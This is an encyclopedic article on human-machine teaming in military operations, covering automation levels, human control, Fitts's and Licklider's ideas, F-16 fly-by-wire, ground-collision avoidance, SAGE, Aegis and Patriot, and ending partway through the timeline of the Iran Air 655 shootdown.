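# Human-machine teaming in military operations, from the cockpit to AI-assisted command

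## What human-machine teaming means

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems share a task and adjust to each other's actions. Armed forces use the term for a pilot who gives orders to uncrewed aircraft flying alongside, an air-defence crew whose computer tracks and ranks incoming missiles, and a headquarters staff whose software drafts plans. In each case, someone has decided which parts of the work go to the person and which to the machine, a decision engineers call function allocation. The term "human-machine teaming" is fairly new, but the practice goes back at least to the 1950s, when air-defence crews began to work with computers.

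The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept paper meant to guide the armed forces out to 2035, comes closest to an official British definition. It describes human-machine teams as integrating people, artificial intelligence and robotics into fighting systems that "exploit the capabilities of people and technologies to outperform our opponents". This gives a purpose more than a test, since almost any weapon with a crew and a computer would qualify. The glossary has entries for "automated system" and "autonomous system" but none for teaming. The description also assumes that combining people and machines works better. The ministry's prominent example is a 2005 chess tournament, open to any mix of people and computers, in which two amateurs with three computers finished ahead of stronger players and more powerful machines. Chess has fixed rules and both players can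 see every piece, so the result applies only loosely to war.

In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a committee of US scientists adopts a narrower definition from 2007, in which a team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Members of such a team depend on one another, so each one's contribution changes with what the others do. A soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the committee counts none of them as a teammate. It also excludes groups of people who each report to a superior officer and receive orders back without dealing with one another. On this view, an AI system is part of a team only if it and the people depend on each other's work and it has some freedom to act without waiting for an instruction.

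By that standard, much of the equipment labeled "teaming" would fail, and the National Academies committee conceded in the early 2020s that AI systems still fell well short of being effective teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word. He argues that designers cannot build a machine that lives up to it, and that users will do better with terms such as "supertool", which make it clear that the machine serves the person's goals. The committee keeps "teammate" as a target for designers and denies that it implies equal authority (dogs have long served in military units without holding command). Both sides want the human in charge, so they disagree mainly about how the word affects the people who use the machine. An officer who thinks of software as a colleague may give it the benefit of the doubt, as they would a colleague. That would increase automation bias, the tendency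 to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report.

The machine in a human-machine team can be software alone. Discussion of teaming in the US military developed around uncrewed vehicles, but the Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) urged the Pentagon to widen its definitions to include decision-support software, which sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The wider definition makes sense because a program that ranks targets can affect the use of force as much as a drone does.

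### Between automation and autonomy

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. A ship's autopilot is an example. Once the officer of the watch switches it on, it holds the heading regardless of what else the officer is doing. In a human-machine team, by contrast, the division of work can change during the task. The UK Ministry of Defence wants operators to be able to raise the level of automation quickly and "park" uncrewed vehicles on low-risk jobs, so that they can focus on whatever is ambiguous. It also requires the machine to raise an alert early enough for a person to understand the situation, decide and act.

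Full autonomy lies at the other end, where the machine does the whole task and has no person to adjust to. This border is much harder to draw. The British glossary reserves "autonomous" for a system capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", and no weapon in service in 2018 clearly met that standard. The ministry could therefore state that it operated no lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that Phalanx, a shipboard gun that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles, was "very highly automated". Another definition requires only that a weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Phalanx in its automatic mode meets this definition but not the British one.

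An annex to the British paper accepts that there is no agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, and that even a landmine can fit some of the looser military uses of "autonomous". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, welcomed this as new flexibility in *Shifting definitions* (2018) and attributed it to pressure from civil society and Parliament. Legislators in Nevada had a similar problem with cars. They once defined an autonomous car as one that substitutes AI for human decisions, found that this covered anti-lock brakes and crash-avoidance systems, and repealed the law.

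### Four functions and ten levels

It is more useful to ask which parts of a job a machine does, and how much of each, than to ask whether the machine is autonomous. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave engineers a way to answer this by splitting any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can set the level of automation for each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. They cared about this split because automation changes the work people do as well as removing some of it.

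Take a warship whose radar picks up an unidentified aircraft heading towards it.

- **Acquiring information.** The radar sweeps the sky, separates the echo from the clutter of the waves and sends a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. With no automation, an operator watches the raw display and marks each blip by hand.
- **Analysing it.** Software works out course, speed and height, predicts how close the aircraft will come, compares the track with known airline routes and attaches a label such as "unknown" or "hostile". Without software, an officer plots the track and reasons from it.
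- **Choosing.** Somebody or something settles on a response: call the aircraft by radio, turn the ship, jam the aircraft's radar, wait, or fire.
- **Acting.** The ship does it. For a missile this means preparing the launcher, firing, and guiding the weapon to the target.

Engineers describe how far each function is automated using a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate undersea vehicles and robot arms. Divers were then close to the limit of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so the useful designs combined human control with some automation. The middle column below follows the restatement of the scale by Parasuraman and colleagues, and the right-hand column applies it to the imaginary warship's choice.

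| Level | What the computer does | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists the three that can still work in time |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends a missile |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The missile launches when the officer presses a key |
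| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The missile launches in 15 seconds unless the officer cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The missile launches and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer learns of the launch by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The officer may never see a message |
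| 10 | Chooses and acts without reference to the person | The officer has no part in it |

On an ordinary patrol near a busy air route, the captain might leave acquisition and analysis almost wholly automatic, so that the radar tracks everything in range and the software labels it without being prompted. The choice of whether to fire stays at level 1, which means officers discuss it and decide. If they decide to fire, the launch sequence after the key press is automatic again. The ship is then highly automated in three functions and manual in one. When intelligence warns of a missile attack, the captain can turn a switch to move the choice to level 6, leaving the other three functions unchanged. A description of the ship's automation therefore has to give the level of each function at a particular time.

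The four functions affect one another. An officer at level 1 chooses freely, but from a picture that software has already sorted and labelled. If the software has wrongly labelled something "hostile", the officer decides on a false premise. At level 3, the officer never sees the responses that the computer has removed. The UK Ministry of Defence warned against filtering that leaves the operator one rational option, and called the result "the illusion of a human made decision". A low level of automation in choosing is therefore weak evidence of human control unless the level for analysis is also known.

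British policy has since made this kind of breakdown compulsory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires project teams to analyse how functions are divided between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy, partly to show that humans remain accountable for what the system does. The ministry had already rejected automating whatever is easy to automate and leaving the rest to people, arguing that this produces cheap and fragile systems.

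### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a shorter scale. A person is in the loop if the machine needs approval for each action, on the loop if the person can stop an action the machine has begun, and out of the loop if neither is true. On the ladder, the officer is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 8 up. At level 7, the officer is on the loop if the crew can still destroy the missile in flight when the message arrives, and out of the loop otherwise.

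These labels describe what authority a person has, but not whether the person can use it. An aircraft flying toward a ship at 450 knots covers a nautical mile every eight seconds. If the ship's radar finds it 60 miles out, the officer has eight minutes to call it by radio, look up the airline timetable and ask another ship for a second opinion. If it appears from behind a headland 3 miles away, the officer has 24 seconds to decide from a symbol on a screen. The approval key and the label are the same in both cases. An officer on the loop with eight minutes to cancel has more influence over the outcome than one in the loop with 24 seconds to approve.

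The National Academies committee proposed a measure for AI systems that is also useful for crews. The measure is the time needed to resolve an uncertainty divided by the time available, and the committee wants this ratio to stay well below 1. Suppose the warship needs three minutes to identify the aircraft. If it detects the aircraft at 60 miles, the ratio is 180 seconds over 480, or about 0.4. At 20 miles, the ratio is 180 over 160, which is above 1, so the officer must approve or refuse before anyone knows what the aircraft is.

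Operators are limited by attention as well as time. In 2016 trials by British defence scientists and the company QinetiQ, operators could handle four or five uncrewed systems at once, provided that none of them needed concentration. When one did, operators paid much less attention to the others. Flying a single drone through difficult terrain under threat takes a person's full attention, so an officer who is formally on the loop for six aircraft may in practice be watching only one.

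The phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to name what the labels omit. It means that people must keep enough understanding, time, influence and responsibility each time force is used.

### Command and control

The difference between command and control matters for human-machine teaming. Command means setting the purpose, accepting the risk and bearing the responsibility, while control means directing the execution. Soldiers use "command and control" as one term, and the British glossary defines the two together as a single system for designing and carrying out joint action.

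The warship's captain exercises command by giving orders before the aircraft appears: protect the tanker, warn any unknown aircraft twice, hold fire until it comes within 20 miles, and accept the risk that this lets an attacker come closer. Control is the work of assigning a missile to the track, pointing the guidance radar and timing a second shot. Computers are good at this work, and a captain who hands it to them still has full command. The UK Ministry of Defence takes roughly this view, saying that risk "will remain a human responsibility" while commanders raise or lower the level of automation as circumstances change.

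The separation is less clear once orders become software. A rule to open fire at 20 miles determines how much danger the ship will accept and how much it will impose on a lost airliner. If the captain chose the distance, the machine is carrying out a command decision. But if it was the manufacturer's default and no one aboard looked at it, the captain is answerable for a risk that someone else accepted. Teaming has also moved up towards command. In *Decision-making*, written for a British project on the future of command and control, Walker and Smeddle (2024) examined how "human-machine teamed decision-makers" make decisions.

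The person is often left with supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system and watching it instead of operating it directly. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation had created more and more jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### Three duties in the law of armed conflict

However people and machines divide the work, the law places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. The main written source of these duties is a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but the US military's law manual contains versions of all three duties below. The treaty's definition of "attack" includes defensive fire, so in wartime the duties apply to the warship too.

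*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. So the crew has to decide whether the radar echo is a bomber or an airliner.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Even if the aircraft is a bomber, an airliner may be flying close behind it, and the missile could hit the airliner instead.

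*Precautions in attack* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected civilian harm would be excessive. For the crew, this means making radio calls, checking the airline timetable and being ready to cancel the attack.

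The duties fall unevenly across the four functions. Distinction depends on acquiring and analysing information. Machines are often good at this, although they still cannot tell a combatant from a child who has picked up a gun, an example given by the UK Ministry of Defence. Proportionality is judged when choosing what to do, and requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Precautions apply to all four functions and take time, which automation is supposed to save. The ministry has suggested that some highly automated weapons might one day respect distinction and proportionality better than people do, and that a state could then struggle to justify not using them. Engineers could test this for distinction by counting misidentifications, but there is no agreed measure for proportionality.

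## Pilots and automated aircraft, from 1951 to automatic collision avoidance

### Fitts's list

Research on function allocation began with civil air traffic. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a new traffic-control system, paid ten psychologists to identify what the board needed to know about the people who would work in the system. The group, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, first had to guess which jobs people would still do, so its report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), compared people with the machines of the day.

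| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part when needed | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
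| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The group called its comparison a starting point and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. But engineers have often read the list as instructions to automate the right-hand column and leave the rest to people.

Fitts's group advised against the obvious arrangement, in which a machine does the work and a person watches and takes over if it fails. The group thought this was one of the worst jobs to give anyone who has to stay alert. People grow bored and inattentive over long quiet spells, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make sensible decisions when the equipment suddenly breaks down. The group preferred to have people do the work and machines check it, with equipment that would make it impossible to assign two aircraft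 to the same block of space. The railways already did something similar, with people moving the traffic and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. The chairman of the sponsoring committee expected readers to dispute this advice, and the group itself wanted someone to test it.

Critics of the list have two main complaints. The first is that it treats abilities as fixed. Software now recognises patterns and learns general rules from examples, both of which Fitts listed as human strengths. The 1951 table is therefore out of date, but a new table would fix this problem.

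The other complaint is that the list treats tasks as separable, which no new table can fix. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that people and machines complement each other, so comparing them ability by ability is a mistake. When an autopilot flies the landing approach, for example, the pilot has a different job, watching the autopilot, and does it with less recent practice at landing. Fitts's group had already warned that pilots who relied on automatic landing equipment might lose their skill in landing by hand. Fitts later called the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Engineers kept using it, probably because it gives them a way to decide whether to automate a given function, which the idea of complementarity does not.

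### Licklider's symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to work on problems together, passing them back and forth. In the spring and summer of 1957 he had tried to record what he did during what he considered working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took him several hours to convert their figures, after which he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He also found, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

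Licklider had studied only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. But if his days were at all typical, a fast machine that took over the clerical work would change which questions people had time to ask.

In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with very improbable events, which together are too common to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and display the results. Where it had enough data for a formal statistical analysis, it would also make a first evaluation of suggested courses of action. This division resembles Fitts's two columns, but Licklider expected the contributions to blend so completely in many operations that an analyst would struggle to separate them. For example, a person might ask a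 question, see from the computer's graph that it was the wrong question, and ask another.

Licklider named the idea after the relationship between the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food. He thought older machines had no such relationship with their operators. They were examples of what an earlier writer called "mechanically extended man", in which the person supplies all the initiative and the machine extends the person's reach or eyesight. Licklider also criticized the large computer systems of the 1950s. Their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do whatever could not feasibly be automated and to help the system more than it helped them.

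One of Licklider's examples was directing a battle. A commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. It prints a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation, and by then the battle is over. Licklider wanted a computer that a commander could consult during the fighting, as one consults a colleague with different skills. Symbiosis was therefore, from the start, an idea about command at least as much as about the cockpit.

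J. C. R. Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last, conceding that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things. An Air Force study group had estimated that by 1980 machines might do much thinking of military significance on their own. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

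### Fly-by-wire in the F-16

In the cockpit, the closest coupling of person and computer first appeared in a more basic task, keeping the aircraft pointed the right way. On older aircraft, rods, cables or hydraulics linked the pilot's stick to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Designers also made the airframe stable, so that if a gust pushed the nose up, the airflow tended to push it down again.

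The F-16, an American fighter that first flew in 1974, is slightly unstable in pitch at subsonic speeds. If a gust lifts the nose, the airflow pushes it up further, and without a correction the aircraft soon goes out of control. General Dynamics, the manufacturer, accepted this instability to reduce drag, keep more of the wing's lift and let the aircraft turn more sharply. In a conventional, stable aircraft, the tail usually has to push down to keep the nose up, which offsets some of the wing's lift and adds drag.

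No pilot could make the necessary corrections by hand for a whole flight, so a computer makes them. Sensors measure how fast the aircraft is rotating, how many g it is pulling and the angle at which it meets the air. Continuously, from take-off to landing, the computer compares these readings with what the pilot is asking for, works out how to move the control surfaces, and sends the command through electrical wires. The early F-16s had four parallel electronic channels because a complete computer failure would mean losing the aircraft.

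The pilot therefore uses the stick to command the aircraft's motion. Pulling it back commands a certain number of g, and pushing it sideways commands a certain rate of roll. The pilot does not know where the tail surfaces are at that moment and does not need to. However hard the pilot pulls, the computer limits the aircraft to about 9 g, and to less when the aircraft is flying slowly with its nose high. On the first F-16s the stick did not move, and instead measured the force of the pilot's hand.

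Engineers must decide how sharply an aircraft responds to the pressure of the pilot's hand, and they initially made the prototype too sensitive in roll. In January 1974 the test pilot Phil Oestricher was making a fast run along the runway, with no intention of flying, when the aircraft began to rock from side to side because each of his corrections overshot. The tail was scraping the ground, and he decided that taking off was safer than staying down. He landed about six minutes later, and the engineers then reduced the sensitivity.

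In terms of the four functions, the pilot still chooses the manoeuvre and the computer carries it out. This division matches Fitts's list, which assigns fast, repetitive control to machines. Licklider would probably have called the computer an extension of the pilot's arm, although the pilot cannot do without it. Computer control also created a new hazard, because a pilot can now reach very high g in moments with a squeeze of the hand, and rapid g drains blood from the brain. Some pilots lose consciousness without warning while the computer continues to fly the aircraft smoothly towards the ground.

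### The Pilot's Associate

Between about 1986 and 1992, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to build something much closer to Licklider's partnership. Their Pilot's Associate was software meant to help the lone pilot of an advanced fighter think. Lockheed led work on a version for air combat and McDonnell Aircraft on one for attacking ground targets. The Associate mainly advised the pilot, unlike the AI agents that later flew fighters themselves.

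Its designers divided the work among cooperating modules. If a missile battery's radar comes on ahead of a pilot flying to intercept a bomber, the *situation assessment* module combines the sensor reports, identifies the radar and estimates the danger. *System status* checks the aircraft's condition, such as whether the jammer works and how much fuel is left. *Mission planning* searches for a new route around the battery that still reaches the bomber in time. *Tactics planning* works out which way to turn, when to jam and whether to fire in the next minute or so. The *pilot-vehicle interface* selects what to display and has to avoid overloading a busy pilot, even with good advice.

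To choose well, the interface needed information about what the pilot was trying to do. Asking the pilot would have taken up the attention that the Associate was supposed to save, so the designers had the software infer intent from the pilot's actions. It used a stored network that linked high-level goals such as "survive" to the plans that could achieve them, and each plan to the actions it would involve.

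Suppose the pilot turns hard left, dives and switches on the jammer. The software first checks whether these actions belong to the current plan, the interception. They do not, so it searches the network for another plan that explains them and fits the situation. Evading a missile involves turning, diving and jamming, and there is a missile battery ahead, so the software adopts evasion as the pilot's probable plan. It passes this to the other modules, which drop the interception and start working on escape. The interface brings up the threat display. If no plan explains an action, the software treats it as a possible mistake and may warn the pilot.

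The software can misinterpret a maneuver, since a hard left turn could equally be the start of an attack on a second aircraft. It may then remove a display just when the pilot needs it. The designers tried to limit this risk by keeping pilots in charge and letting them decide in advance which tasks the software could do on its own. They also held that the Associate must save pilots more effort than it took to manage.

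All the demonstrations took place in simulators. The early ones ran slower than real time, but by the end Lockheed had a version that kept up with a pilot flying a simulated mission. It was an achievement to have separately built modules work from one shared plan and revise it without a typed command when the pilot changed course. The demonstrations were weaker evidence of how the system would perform in combat, because the developers knew the scenarios and a simulator cannot reproduce the ambiguous sensor readings or the fear of a real fight.

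The Air Force never put the complete system into a fighter, and several things counted against it. The software needed more computing power than a fighter of that period could easily carry. Engineers had built its knowledge by hand from interviews with pilots, so they had to rewrite rules and retest how they interacted whenever the enemy had a new missile or tactics changed. Defence budgets also fell after the Cold War, and the next fighter, the F-22, already had its own avionics programme. The US Army took the idea further in the 1990s with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which it flew on an Apache attack helicopter. Its designers added a small panel showing the software's estimate of which task each crew member was doing, so that the crew could correct mistakes.

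### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A much narrower system did reach the squadrons. "Controlled flight into terrain" means flying a working aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died this way in the last two months of 2014, one after becoming disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other on a landing approach in the Middle East.

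The F-16 already had a ground warning, but Fighter Sweep, a website with a pilot's view of the subject, described it as usually late, prone to false alarms, and unable to take control. The laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin spent nearly three decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take control of the aircraft.

1. The aircraft finds its position by satellite navigation and looks up the surrounding ground in a digital terrain map. From this the software builds a profile of the terrain ahead.
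2. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow through an automatic recovery, given its present speed, height and attitude.
3. As long as that path clears the ground, the software does nothing. When the path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over.
4. The autopilot rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain, then gives control back. As Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* makes clear, the pilot can end the recovery at any time.

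Rough arithmetic shows why the autopilot takes over so late and why a warning is a poor substitute. An F-16 diving at 500 knots, 30 degrees below the horizon, loses about 420 feet every second. If its wings are already level, it needs about 730 feet to pull out of the dive at a steady 5 g. Over flat ground the autopilot could therefore wait until the aircraft was a little above that height, allowing for a safety margin and the time needed to build up g. Fitts's 1951 report cited an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them their instruments and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls. In this dive the aircraft would lose another 650 feet during that delay, so a warning has to sound at nearly twice the height at which the autopilot can act. Many pilots diving at that height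 are doing so on purpose, and they will learn to ignore the warning.

The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then preventing collisions. They put collision prevention last because a fighter that suddenly climbed in the middle of a close formation could kill two crews. Pilots also fly F-16s near the ground deliberately, on strafing runs and low-level flights, and the base's account says that the designers took care not to interfere with these. Because of this ranking, some crashes will still happen. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the developers, forecasts that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground.

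By the autumn of 2010, Air Combat Command, which provides the US Air Force's combat aircraft, had counted 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries by the collision avoidance system without a failure. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots' lives within four months. The Air Force Reserve Command dates the first installations to 2013.

A pilot who blacked out in May 2016 remembered starting to roll and pull while watching his instructor. He next remembered waking to the word "recover", by which time the autopilot had already rolled the aircraft upright and raised the nose. He said in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that his vision usually narrows first under high g, but that day it did not.

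The laboratory's official count is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, has since given a higher figure. Tal Galaor, who heads its Israeli arm, told a conference in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That is hard to doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but a conscious pilot might have pulled up without the system.

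The system has since spread beyond the American F-16. Galaor announced a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit it to Israeli F-16s. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler jamming aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The division of work is slightly different on the F-35, which received the technology in 2019. Its system prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot does not respond, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

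### Why pilots accepted being overruled

Automatic collision avoidance began as protection for test flights, and when engineers proposed it for ordinary squadrons they met opposition, including from fighter pilots, according to Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue*. Pilots had good reason to be wary, because the ground warnings they were used to had given false alarms, and a false alarm is worse when it moves the aircraft than when it only makes a noise.

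Auto GCAS's late takeover probably did the most to change pilots' minds. A pilot flying well, even very low, should rarely feel the system act. When it does act, the pilot has almost no time left to do anything better, so it takes away very little real choice. The Pilot's Associate was useful only if it stepped in while the pilot still had several sensible options, and it then had to infer which one the pilot wanted. Auto GCAS only has to assume that the pilot does not want to hit the ground, which is nearly always true.

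The override also helped, although its value is partly symbolic. It formally keeps the pilot on the loop, but an unconscious pilot cannot use it, and a disoriented one may use it wrongly. It matters most when a conscious pilot sees that the system has made a mistake. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can also trigger the same kind of automatic recovery by hand, which makes the system seem less like a supervisor and more like a tool they control.

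The doubters flew in the same squadrons as pilots the system had saved. O'Sullivan, a pilot who saw it work at first hand, told the Reserve Command that "it does what it's supposed to and it works". The Air Force also had a financial motive. According to Air Combat Command, a researcher named Mapes calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 in replacement aircraft, and this work led the service to approve the system.

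Auto GCAS comes close to what Fitts's group wanted in 1951, because the person does the work and the machine monitors for one kind of fatal mistake. It can have full authority for a few seconds because maps reliably show where the ground is, everyone agrees that the aircraft should not hit it, and an unnecessary recovery usually does no more than spoil a manoeuvre. An officer deciding whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft may have just as little time, but no map shows which aircraft are hostile, and firing unnecessarily can kill everyone on board.

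## Commanders supervising automated air defence, 1958 to 2003

### SAGE

Command posts were automated well before fighter cockpits had fly-by-wire. In the summer of 1958, the US Air Force opened a centre at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey, the first in the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network for finding and intercepting Soviet bombers. More than 20 centres followed. Each was a windowless concrete building with two large IBM computers, one in use and one on standby.

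The computer first combined data from many radar stations into a single picture. The stations turned their echoes into digital messages and sent them down telephone lines. The computer converted each echo to a position on a common map and matched it with earlier echoes to build a track with a course and a speed. Operators watched the tracks as symbols on their consoles. An operator pointed a light gun at a symbol and pressed buttons to ask about the track or to give the computer information about it.

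SAGE held the flight plans that pilots had filed, and identification officers investigated any track that did not match one. If a track looked hostile, a weapons director chose an interceptor. The computer calculated the heading, height and speed the fighter needed to reach the bomber, sent them by radio and updated them as the bomber moved. The pilot could follow these commands on a display or let the autopilot fly them. In the F-106, a 1959 fighter, the autopilot could fly most of the interception, leaving the pilot to take off, make the final attack and land. The computer sent the same steering commands to the Bomarc missile.

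In SAGE, officers still decided whether a track was hostile and whether to send a weapon after it, while the computer did most of the tracking and steering. Many later command systems divide the work similarly. SAGE operators also did tasks that the designers had not managed to automate, such as starting tracks by hand where the computer could not handle clutter. This manual work fits the complaint that Licklider, who had worked on SAGE as a psychologist, made about the large computer systems of the 1950s.

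SAGE never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how well its officers would have judged one. They would have had some time, since a bomber flying at 500 knots takes 24 minutes to cover 200 nautical miles. Ballistic missiles are many times faster, and the US Army briefly deployed a system called Safeguard against them in the 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Safeguard as nearly autonomous, with the computer controlling the battle once an officer gave permission to start. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's air defences for more than 35 years, thinks this was reasonable for a system built to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. But engineers then adapted Safeguard's engagement logic for Patriot, a missile system that operates in the same sky as airliners and friendly aircraft.

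### Operating modes of Aegis and Patriot

Aegis, which entered service on US cruisers in 1983, links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill", able to track more than 100 targets. The crew controls much of it by writing rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes had a rule to label an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another rule made the system send a coded identification challenge to every track once a minute.

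The Army began fielding Patriot, which fires from trucks, in 1984. The table gives Hawley's account of its two modes. The description of the four Aegis settings comes from *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger.

| Setting | What the computer does | What people must do or can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | Tracks targets and displays them | Operators start each step of an engagement |
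| Aegis, semi-automatic | Prepares part of the engagement for tracks that match the crew's rules | A person orders the shot |
| Aegis, Auto SM | Prepares most of the engagement | A person still orders the shot |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at any track that matches the rules | A person can order the system to hold fire |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Classifies the target and prepares the engagement | Nothing launches unless the operator authorises it |
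| Patriot, automatic | Classifies the target and fires | The operator can halt the engagement |

In either Patriot mode, the operator can also abort a missile in flight. On the ten-level scale, Patriot's semi-automatic mode is level 5 and its automatic mode is level 6, so moving a switch takes the operator from in the loop to on the loop.

The operator's display matters as much as the switch. An Aegis operator who selects a track can read its identity, course, speed, altitude and response to identification challenges on a small screen. In 1988 the large shared displays used by the captain showed tracks as symbols on a map and could not show altitude in real time. A Patriot operator sees a symbol that shows how the computer has classified the object. In automatic mode, the operator has few ways to influence the engagement other than stopping it.

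The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, partly because early studies, including Hawley's, found its rules too rigid for ambiguous aircraft. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Iraq's Al Hussein missile had a flight time of six to seven minutes, and the later Al Samoud three to four, according to slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Patriot can engage only near the end of the flight, when there is too little time for a person to manage each step. Hawley says the Army was overconfident after the war, began to rely on automatic mode, and reduced the training and experience of its crews.

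### The time budget for Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft, and climbed towards the ship. The crew shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Aegis recorded the engagement, so the official inquiry could reconstruct it almost to the second. The times and distances below come from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), except the distances at key turn and launch, which are calculated from the aircraft's speed.

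| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Event | Seconds left before the key turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47:00 | 47 | The radar detects the aircraft | 425 |
| 06:49 | 40 | The crew broadcasts its first warning | about 300 |
| 06:50 | 34 | An operator reports an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew | about 240 |
| 06:51 | 28 | The crew tells the regional naval commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away | about 180 |
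| 06:52 | 20 | The captain decides to wait | about 120 |
| 06:53:45 | 15 | An operator is about to start reporting that the aircraft is descending | 20 |
| 06:54:05 | 11 to 12 | The captain turns the firing key | 0 |
| 06:54:22 | about 10 | Two missiles leave the launchers | |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | The missiles hit | |

Captain Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and spent most of that time dealing with the boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and equipment off the desks. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

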